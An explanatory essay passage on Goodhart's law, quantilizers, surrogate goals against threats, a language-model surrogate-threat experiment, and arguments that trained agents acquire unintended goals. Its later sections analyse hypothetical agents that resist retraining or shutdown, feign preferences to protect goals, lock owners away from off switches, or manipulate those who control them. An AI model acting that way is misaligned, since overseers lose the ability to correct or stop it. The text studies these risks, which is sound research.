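A developer can make the score light-tailed by capping it, but this may make it a worse proxy. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a capped reward would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

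### When errors depend on true value

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Thomas and Kwa expect complicated plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. A commenter on their post points out that an expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally a good guide to its quality, but would be worthless if the proposal had been written with superhuman skill at manipulation. Errors caused by manipulation aren't random. Mathematics is a more favourable case because a computer can check even a complicated formal proof.

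Even errors that are light-tailed and zero on average can cause failure if they depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues imagine a grader that is exactly right about very good and very bad options but makes normally distributed errors about those with a true value between −1 and 1. Extremely high scores then come much more often from mediocre options with lucky errors than from options that deserve them. Expected true value stops rising, though it would have kept rising if the errors had been the same size but independent of true value. (Its limit is 1, not 0 as they state, because selection favours the best of the mediocre options.) Making a grader more accurate about excellent work can therefore make optimisation less useful if the grader stays unreliable about everything else.

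Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes by what happens as the selected score rises:

| Outcome | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It rises to its maximum, and the score remains informative about it |
| Benign | It rises to its maximum, although its correlation with the score shrinks to zero |
| Weak | Its expected value stays below some level short of the maximum |
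| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

The normal example above is benign because the options with very high scores are all very good, even though a slightly higher score among them is almost no evidence that an option is better. A designer who noticed only that the correlation vanishes might stop optimizing for no good reason.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that dependence does not change this in the normal case, provided the goal varies more than the error. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance, then the expected goal at high scores is roughly

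(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

times the score. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the half found earlier. The condition about variance is important. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so selecting a score of 4 gives an expected goal of −1. Here the errors are large and tend to favour bad options, and optimising does harm even though nothing is heavy-tailed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example of the strong case, in which the goal cannot fall below zero and the largest errors are heavy-tailed and occur when the goal is close to zero. As the selected score rises, the expected goal shrinks towards zero. Surprisingly, it shrinks faster if the errors have a lighter tail. A designer therefore needs to know both how common large errors are and which options tend to have them.

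A designer can sometimes do without this information by comparing the likely end result with the present. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth makes this comparison for proxies that leave out something valuable, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource model. In one example, the true value of a situation is its happiness x plus its beauty y. Limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can fall below zero. Maximising happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total value of 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

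Neth concludes that full optimisation is sure to leave things worse than they are now if two conditions hold. Some feature omitted from the measure must be above its minimum today, and every possible situation with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the present one. People can often judge whether these conditions hold without measuring anything exactly. A university department that rewards staff for the number of papers they publish can ask whether a flood of insignificant papers would be worse than what it produces now. But the department must first realise that the measure omits significance, and the answer won't show how soon the harm would begin.

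### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues offer a way to stop optimizing before the harm begins. Like Skalse and colleagues, they treat policies as points in a solid region with flat sides, and rewards as directions in that region. The angle between two directions measures how much the rewards differ.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in two dimensions. Suppose the true reward points 40 degrees away from the proxy. Training begins inside the region and moves straight along the proxy direction, so each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and cos 40° = 0.77 to the true reward. When it reaches the edge of the region, it has to turn and follow the edge. If the path turns 30 degrees further from the true reward, the true reward still rises, by cos 70° = 0.34 per unit. If it turns 60 degrees further, the true reward falls by 0.17 per unit while the proxy still rises by 0.5.

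The designer doesn't know the direction of the true reward, but may know that it is within some angle θ of the proxy. The rule is to stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. In the example, θ is 40° and sin θ is 0.64. After the 30-degree turn, the proxy rises by 0.87 per unit, so training can continue. After the 60-degree turn, it rises by only 0.5, so training should stop. If the true reward is within θ of the proxy, it cannot have fallen by then.

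Karwowski and colleagues tested this in many small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated networks of states. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. This supports the view that failure is common but depends on the case. The percentage depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it cannot be applied to real systems.

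However, the rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because it guards against the worst case. In the example, the edge might have turned the path 60 degrees towards the true reward instead of away from it. Continuing would then have increased the true reward, but the proxy's gain would have been the same, so the rule would still have stopped training.

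Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ in advance, either by having experts judge a sample of the agent's behaviour or by considering how much data went into learning the proxy. This is realistic for tasks experts can judge. But if the estimate is too low, the rule may in the worst case offer no protection.

Machine learning engineers already use a simpler form of early stopping. They hold back some examples from training and stop when results on those examples get worse. Fronsdal, in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, trained a small neural network on ten data points and found that its errors on other data fell for the first ten rounds of training and then rose. At about the point where they began to rise, the angle between the direction that improved results on the training data and the direction that improved results on the other data passed 90 degrees. An engineer can run this check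 without knowing anything about θ, but needs held-back examples that reflect the real objective.

Neth points out that it can be difficult even to tell whether things are getting better or worse. The harm may be delayed, or something unrelated to the optimisation may have caused it. A government that sees its schools decline after introducing a new target cannot be sure that the target caused the decline.

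### Choosing at random from the better options

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the harm even when the designer doesn't know where the proxy is wrong. The designer first chooses a base distribution of actions, such as the actions that people would take in the same situation. A quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the best fraction q of them (weighted by how likely they are), and picks one at random. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the best 1% of what people might have done. A smaller q means more optimisation pressure.

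Suppose each action has some hidden cost c that is never negative. Then

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the total probability and scales it up to 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm from each action therefore grows by at most the same factor. If people would cause a certain kind of disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most once in ten thousand.

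This holds for every possible harm, including harms nobody has thought of, whether or not errors are heavy-tailed or depend on true value. It also removes the weakness that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL penalty. In the earlier example, the new policy made outputs scoring above 1,000 ten million times more likely, from one in a billion to one in a hundred, while adding little divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make them at most a hundred times more likely.

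The same limit restricts what a quantilizer can achieve. If people would find a brilliant solution only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in ten million. The guarantee weakens over a series of decisions if the harm comes from a particular combination of them. A quantilizer that makes ten separate choices with q = 0.01 can make a given sequence of actions up to 100¹⁰ times more likely. Designers can avoid this by applying the method once to a whole plan, but then they need a base distribution of whole plans.

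They also need to know that the base distribution is safe enough to bear a hundredfold increase in risk. They can check this for common accidents using records of human decisions, but such records are much less useful for rare disasters. If a company has records of 1,000 decisions and none led to disaster, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. With q = 0.01, the bound would then allow a disaster in 30% of decisions. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the company would need records of about 300,000 decisions without a disaster, made in conditions like those its AI system will face.

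## Surrogate goals added on purpose to absorb threats

Proxies fail when they stop tracking the intended objective. A protective surrogate doesn't have to track anything, but it does have to attract threats.

Baumann imagines someone who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She makes herself also care strongly that nobody ever makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist who would have threatened her life can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, she survives. Few people could change what they care about like this, so Baumann proposes it mainly for AI systems. An AI that controls valuable resources and has learned what people want could receive threats against whatever those people value most, including their lives.

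### What the decoy saves

Bob, the businessman whose rival Alice threatens him with negative advertising, shows how much is at stake. Suppose Alice demands something worth 30 to Bob, and the advertising would do him 100 of harm. His AI agent has to guess whether she is bluffing, and it concedes 60% of the time. When it refuses, she carries out the threat half of the time. Bob's expected loss is

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 18 + 20 = 38.

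Now suppose the agent minds Alice burning money exactly as much as it minds the advertising, and she threatens to burn money instead. The agent concedes just as often, but it no longer costs Bob anything if she carries out the threat:

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0 = 18.

Alice's expected gain is the same as before. If the demand is also worth 30 to her and she would lose 10 by carrying out either threat, it is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 16. The agent still acts as if 38 were at stake, so it bargains the same way.

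Even with the surrogate, Bob still loses the remaining 18 because his agent sometimes gives in. He could try to save that too by committing the agent to refuse every threat. But this would hurt Alice, and Baumann warns that threateners may punish such a commitment by attacking something the target really cares about. Bob could also pay Alice to leave him alone. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that he would then have to estimate what she could otherwise have got out of him, which he doesn't need to do with a surrogate.

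### Safe Pareto improvements

The saving doesn't depend on the percentages in this example. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalise the idea to people who leave a strategic decision to representatives whose behaviour they cannot predict. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the representatives would have acted.

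The main example is a dispute between two countries over a desert with oil under it. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission. A country can raise an army or send only its leader, and either way can demand the desert or hold back. If both countries raise armies, their payoffs are as follows, with the row country's payoff first.

| | Other country demands | Other country holds back |
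|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Hold back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both send only their leaders, the payoffs are the same except when both make demands. In that case there is no war, and each country gets 1. But a country without an army gets −5 if the other has one. Raising an army is therefore better whatever the other side does, so both commissions will raise one, and the countries may end up at war.

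The parliaments can avoid this by agreeing on new instructions. The commissions must not use armies and must treat clashing demands as worth −3 to each country, although the parliaments value that outcome at 1. The commissions then face exactly the payoffs in the table, with leaders in place of armies.

The argument needs two assumptions about the commissions. One is that they never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions wouldn't change how they play. The other is that they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if, once the actions have matching labels, each player i's payoffs in one are a rescaled version of those in the other:

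uᵢ = λᵢuᵢ′ + cᵢ, with λᵢ > 0.

If the commissions would have gone to war, they will now make clashing demands, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries' payoffs stay the same.

To state this in general, let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game under the new instructions, and Π the outcome that the representatives reach. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

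for every player, with certainty. Here u measures what the parliaments care about, whatever they have told their commissions to care about. Oesterheld and Conitzer's main theorem is that this holds exactly when some rule links each outcome of the old game to the outcomes that could replace it in the new one, and every replacement is at least as good for everybody. The parliaments therefore need to know which outcomes correspond, but not how likely any of them is.

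If the countries knew the probabilities, they could also calculate the gain. In one equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither side gains by changing alone), each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75, compared with 1 under the new instructions.

Each parliament would still be tempted to raise an army against an unarmed neighbour, which yields 5. The instructions must therefore be to play the new game if the other country has given the same instructions, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional programs like this can achieve any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, provided each player already expects at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In some games, only one side has to change its instructions, as Bob does.

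Finding these improvements is NP-complete when the representatives have to use actions from the original game, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes easy if the representatives instead choose among meaningless tokens and a contract translates the result into real actions.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments to such contracts. One of their examples is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and each gets −9. If only the second driver swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. The second driver could also concede outright, which would give the first 8 and the second 0, but would never choose to. Under the contract, when the tokens come out as "dare" and "swerve", the second driver concedes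 and receives 3 from the first, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. The contract turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, so even the worst outcome improves from −9 to −2. If the players can also sell bets on the result to outsiders, safe improvements exist in almost every game in which the total to be shared isn't fixed.

"Safe" refers only to outcomes for the players. If two firms used such a contract to avoid a price war, both would gain, but their customers would pay higher prices than they would have during the price war.

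### When the threat misses the decoy

Alice chooses her threat based on what she believes about Bob's agent. If she thinks the surrogate is a trick, she will threaten the advertising as before. The agent still cares about that, so Bob neither gains nor loses from having added the surrogate. Convincing her is difficult because an agent that minds burned money invites threats, and so has a reason to hide that it minds. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it.

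Another difficulty, Baumann writes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, is that people usually learn what an agent values by watching what it gives up to get it. An agent that never spends anything to stop money burning shows no sign of caring about it, but one that does spend something wastes Bob's resources. Baumann hopes developers can build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect, though the inspection would have to convince an opponent who suspects a trick.

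Even a convincing surrogate fails if the real threat suits Alice better. She may have a friend who sells her advertising cheaply, or she may expect the campaign to win her some of Bob's customers. Bob may not know this. Baumann suggests making the surrogate threat slightly more attractive to allow for such private information. Suppose Bob's agent concedes to 70% of threats to burn money. Alice then expects to gain 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 19.5 from threatening to burn money. The real threat would bring her only 18 even if the advertising were free, so a discount would not make it the better option. However, Bob's expected loss rises from 18 to 21.

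More attractive threats may also be more frequent. For example, an extortionist may feel safer threatening to make a platinum sphere than making a death threat, which is illegal. If Bob loses 38 per threat without the surrogate and 18 with it, the surrogate leaves him worse off if it makes threats more than about 2.1 times as frequent. If he loses 21 with it, the limit is about 1.8. The ideal surrogate would therefore make threats neither more nor less attractive. This is hard to maintain because new mining technology, for instance, could make platinum spheres much cheaper.

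Alice might also threaten to do both things at once. Baumann recommends a surrogate with no upper limit, such as a sphere that becomes worse as it gets bigger, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Another problem is that a threat to kill someone also puts pressure on her relatives, while a threat against her private surrogate affects only her. Her relatives would need matching surrogates, and it is unclear how large numbers of people or AI systems could coordinate on this.

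Finally, the agent may pursue the surrogate when nobody is threatening anything. An agent with the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned might spend Bob's money campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes in protest. This resembles the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, except that here the designers added the goal on purpose. To reduce this risk, they can choose a surrogate that almost never occurs by accident, like the platinum sphere, or make the goal take effect only in response to a threat. The second option requires a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers to trade, which is difficult.

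### The temptation to refuse

All this assumes that Bob doesn't change how his agent bargains. Once Alice is only threatening to burn money, he has a reason to change it. The table shows his expected loss and her expected gain if he keeps the agent as it is and if he replaces it with one that always refuses.

| Bob's agent | Alice threatens advertising | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
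| Concedes 60% of the time | Bob loses 38, Alice gains 16 | Bob loses 18, Alice gains 16 |
| Always refuses | Bob loses 50, Alice loses 5 | Bob loses nothing, Alice loses 5 |

Bob does better with the agent that sometimes concedes if he faces the real threat, but with the one that always refuses if he faces the surrogate threat. If Alice expects him to switch to the agent that always refuses, she has good reason to ignore the surrogate and threaten the advertising. If he switches and she threatens the advertising anyway, he loses 50, which is more than he would have lost without surrogates.

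This is the main objection in a formal critique by Kovarik. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, cites the critique in its 2026 research agenda. Kovarik adds that Bob need not plan the switch or even notice it. If many firms use agents with surrogates, those whose agents happen to be tougher will lose less and grow faster, so tough agents will spread. Kovarik concludes that surrogates will work in some settings and fail in others, and that nobody can tell which by looking at a threat in isolation.

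Oesterheld accepts part of this. Someone who expects to hand their affairs to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years must not let that change their other decisions in the meantime, such as how to train the AI. But Oesterheld thinks this condition is often easy to meet. An agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new ones. Two parties to a dispute could also send lawyers and agree by contract to pay them according to the surrogate game. Even if the lawyers knew that their clients didn't care about the decoy, they would earn more by taking it seriously, and would have a financial reason to ignore a client who begged them never to give in.

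Oesterheld concedes that clients might hire more aggressive lawyers in the first place. The reply is therefore convincing for a single dispute between parties who already have representatives, but much less convincing for a market in which firms choose new AI agents every few months and can see which ones lose the least.

The Center has tried to state exactly what Bob would have to promise. One candidate is participation independence, which means that his agent demands the same whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. Another is foreknowledge independence, which means that the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part. An agent might insist on 60% of a disputed sum whether or not the other side takes part, but would have asked for only 50% if it hadn't expected a surrogate to make conflict less harmful.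 That agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. The Center doesn't yet know whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, developers may have to install the surrogate before anyone decides how hard the agent should bargain, so that whoever makes that decision has something to lose from the threats.

Oesterheld has raised another difficulty, which the Center calls a gap in the justification for the whole approach. A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than a particular default, but this alone doesn't show that anyone should choose it over some other strategy, such as Bob always refusing.

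### A test with language models

Whatever Bob's incentives are, his agent must be able to treat a harmless threat like a real one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether models can do this in 101 scenarios, written with GPT-4's help and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. Depending on the version, it threatens to respond to a refusal by spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant or by burning the same amount of its own money. They sampled each model's decision 20 times per version and compared how often it gave in.

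The researchers first had to make the models respond sensibly to ordinary threats. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers added instructions to correct both problems.

They then compared four ways of adding the surrogate:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
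- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught a model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to the real ones.
- A three-step procedure had the model check for a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the corresponding real threat, and then respond to the rewritten text in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

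The conversation is fresh because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in, for the same reason as Bob.

Fine-tuning made the models' responses to the two kinds of threat most alike. The three-step procedure was almost as good, and the simple prompt was much worse. Neither of the two better methods detectably changed how the models responded to real threats. To look for side effects, the researchers used 1,216 further scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning although nobody had made a threat. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the models' behaviour.

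| Method | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score considerably lower on general ability tests, mostly because it refused more questions. The three-step procedure had little or no effect on these scores, and the researchers prefer it overall. Its steps are ordinary code, so Bob might also find it easier to show them to Alice than to prove what a model cares about, though the researchers did not test this. Alice would still have to check that he was using that code.

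The paper appeared in April 2026 but used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late 2023. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. That model refused to rewrite so many threats that they had usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages are a poor guide to what these methods would achieve now.

A more lasting limitation is that nobody in the experiment chose which threat to make. The experiment tested whether Bob's agent could keep its side of the arrangement, but not whether Alice would believe that it would, or prefer to threaten the surrogate. The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real business could answer negative advertising with a positive campaign, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be.

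### Choosing a surrogate and keeping it

Two sides that both want a safe Pareto improvement may want different ones. In the desert dispute, either country could propose that it gets the desert whenever the demands clash. Both would prefer payoffs of 2 and 0 to war, but each would rather have the 2. If they cannot agree, they play the original game.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) introduces a partial solution called renegotiation. Each side's program bargains as it otherwise would and proposes a less harmful outcome only if the bargaining fails. In the Center's example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Renegotiation leaves both demands unchanged but replaces the device with an ordinary struggle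 for control.

According to the Center, under certain assumptions each agent would choose such a program for itself, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. The Center wants to find out which of these assumptions are necessary. One assumption is that the agents commit independently, so neither can gain by moving first. Another is that each can verify what the other would have done in situations that never arose. Bob, for instance, would have to prove how his agent would have bargained if Alice had rejected the surrogate.

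A surrogate goal also has to last. Yudkowsky, who CLR says came up with a similar idea independently, objected that an agent that minds platinum spheres has a reason to stop minding them, because nobody could then use them to threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are. But an agent built this way would resist having its goals changed, which would be a serious problem if any of them turned out to be wrong.

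The Center worries about the opposite mistake, that developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when humans can't be consulted, and thinks this would add very little risk. But no human could then check whether the new goal was a harmless surrogate, so the AI's own judgment would be the only safeguard.

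## The view that trained agents acquire goals of their own and will defend them

An AI that protected a decoy goal from change would at least be protecting something its designers had chosen. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect training to produce agents that protect goals nobody chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest recent statement of this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the online material that accompanies it. The argument has five steps:

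1. Training selects for behaviour, not for the motives behind it.
2. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training.
3. A capable agent can know what its designers intended without caring about it.
4. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to keep operating, to keep its goal and to gain resources.
5. An agent with an unintended goal will therefore oppose correction.

### How an unintended goal could arise

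*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* points out that training strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score, much as evolution gave squirrels an urge to hide nuts rather than a plan for the winter. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished what training optimises from what the trained model itself optimises. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) explains that developers may reward a model for the time users spend on a website, while the model learns to optimise some other function internally. Not everyone agrees that models will optimise anything internally.

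In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second step with an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, or it might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner. They think a mixture is most likely. Nobody can tell these motives apart by watching the AI paint the barn. Chatbots present the same problem, because users may give a thumbs-up to an answer that merely pleases them as well as to one that helps.

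Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers which goals an imagined AI research engineer might acquire. The candidates include its written rules, its developers' intentions, a distorted version of either, and reward itself. As an example of distortion, suppose the rules tell the AI to act in humanity's best interests, and it begins to suspect that humanity would be better off if the company slowed down. Thinking about this question takes time away from its tasks, so training favours a version of the AI that considers the company's plans good for humanity. The AI still follows its rules in some sense, but not as its developers meant them.

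Kokotajlo also objects that the intended goals would earn high rewards in training too, so the AI could acquire those instead. The second step doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a good goal, not that a bad goal is likely.

Kokotajlo expects the imagined AI to understand human intentions at least as well as a person does, but notes that it need not adopt them, just as the residents of Hanoi didn't adopt the officials' aims.

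Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more optimistic about what understanding can do. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours in order to test drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and had only that aim. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models don't have to take instructions so literally that they cause disaster. It is weaker evidence about what they care about, because developers reward such answers, and a model that wanted only approval would have given the same one.

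### When resistance pays

So far, the argument explains only why an agent's goal might differ from the intended one. The agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone had an unintended goal, but it did nothing to the people who trained it. To explain why an agent might oppose its trainers, the argument needs the fourth step, which goes back to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot that resists shutdown, breaks into other machines to copy itself and takes resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody programmed it to do these things, but they all help it win at chess. Omohundro called such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's list of goals that are useful for many purposes includes survival, keeping one's present goals,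 better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Whether such a drive leads to resistance depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose. Suppose the barn painter has come to like bright colours, and its owner plans to retrain it to prefer grey. Let S be how much of what it wants the agent expects to get if it resists and succeeds, F how much if it resists and fails, and C how much if it accepts the correction. If p is its chance of success and S is greater than F, resisting pays when

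pS + (1 − p)F > C, or equivalently p > (C − F) / (S − F).

Suppose the painter expects to paint 100 bright walls if it resists retraining successfully. If it accepts retraining, it expects 10, because the owner will still want the occasional red barn. If it resists and fails, it expects none, because the owner will scrap it. It should then resist if its chance of success is above 10%. If retraining would still leave it 90 bright walls, it should resist only if its chance is above 90%. But if the owner will scrap it even if it accepts retraining, it should resist if it has any chance of success, because accepting and failing both leave it with no bright walls.

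A surrogate goal alone isn't enough to make an agent resist retraining. For example, a painting agent that cares only about the wall in front of it, and will finish that wall before it is retrained, gains nothing by resisting.

The inequality also assumes that the agent doesn't mind the act of resisting. Elliott Thornley proved a related theorem in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out in detail. Under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects from staying on will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its off button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad contrasts this with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting found on a walk but drops it when asked. If developers could train an AI to comply in a similar way, it could prefer to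 keep running and still stop on request.

An agent with a good goal can still have an incentive to resist human control. Clark imagines an agent that correctly aims at the total welfare of all people. It has no reason to kill them, but it may have a reason to manipulate the few who can switch it off. If 100 people out of 8 billion hold that power and everyone's welfare counts equally, ruining the lives of all 100 would lower the total by only about one part in 80 million. The agent would accept that loss if it thought leaving them in control risked a larger one. Clark's argument applies only to an agent that regards its goal as settled and expects no benefit from correction.

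### What changes if the agent may be wrong

An agent that is unsure of its objective may accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a robot whose objective is to do what is best for a particular human, but which doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

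If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Its advantage over the robot's next best option is

Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0].

P is the probability the robot assigns to each case, and E is the average value it expects in that case. Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks both cases are possible.

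For example, suppose an action is worth either 10 or −20. If the robot is 70% sure the action is good, acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human will stop the action if it is bad. The table also shows how many mistakes the human can make before the robot does better by acting at once.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Waiting is better if the human errs |
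|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | less than 46% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | less than 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring to a human who never makes mistakes, and does worse by deferring to one who does. Its unwillingness to defer isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also find that designers can't simply make a robot as unsure as possible, because one that is less confident than its evidence warrants does less useful work, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

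In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The AI in Arbital's heroin example goes wrong in much the same way.

A bigger limitation of the off-switch game is its assumption that the robot already wants what is good for the human. The barn painter that likes bright colours may be unsure how many walls it will get to paint, but it learns nothing about which colours are bright from its owner's wish to stop it. Uncertainty makes an agent defer only if it thinks the human knows something relevant to its own goal. The off-switch game is therefore a good answer to overconfidence, but developers can't rely on it if training has given the agent a different goal altogether.

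Later work extends the game or tries to do without it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version in which the players may see only part of the situation to prove that an agent will accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the original result depends on leaving the robot itself and the shutdown signal out of the robot's model of the world. It offers a way to rewrite a goal so that an agent accepts updates even if the agent knows that it exists. An agent with the rewritten goal shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, and it doesn't try to cause or prevent the press.

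### Four ways of acting against a maker

People often speak of an AI "turning against" its makers, which could mean several things. One is side damage, where the AI harms people without trying to affect them. For example, the barn painter might give its owner's family lead poisoning because the brightest paint contains lead.

The agent might lock its owner out of the shed where he keeps its off switch. It would be removing an obstacle, just as it would remove a fallen tree that blocked its way to the wall.

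A painting agent that prefers bright colours might pretend to like grey to protect its goal from retraining. Defending a goal doesn't always involve self-preservation. An agent that wants the world to have more bright walls might resist retraining but accept shutdown if its replacement also liked bright colours. One that wants only to finish today's wall might resist shutdown this afternoon but not mind being retrained tomorrow.

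Finally, it might hurt the owner because it wants him to suffer, so that harm is an aim in itself.

To cause side damage, an agent needs only a different goal and enough power to affect people as it pursues that goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot causes such damage by depleting whatever its proxy omits. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same kind of damage on the largest scale. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a superintelligent AI would steer towards something that seems pointless to us, and human extinction would be a side effect.

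The prediction that an agent will remove obstacles and defend its goal also depends on the instrumental step, and it applies only where resistance would help the agent achieve that goal. The argument doesn't predict that agents will seek harm as an end in itself. Doing so would waste effort under most goals, and none of the five steps makes a cruel goal more likely than any other unintended one. An agent that harms people only as a means has no reason to continue once harm stops being useful, so its makers may be able to offer it a better option.

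### Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorems

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems that seemed to give the fourth step a mathematical basis. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states, where it can move about and stay in whichever state it likes. The four possible end states have different rewards. Shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the ways to arrange those rewards. In the rest, a patient agent will enter the room. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that going where there are more options is optimal for most arrangements of the rewards, provided the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one.

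Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals, but argues that this doesn't show agents will pursue power, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last claim would support a prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Turner and colleagues' theorems concern keeping options open, which an agent may do whether its goal is to help humanity or to drink green tea.

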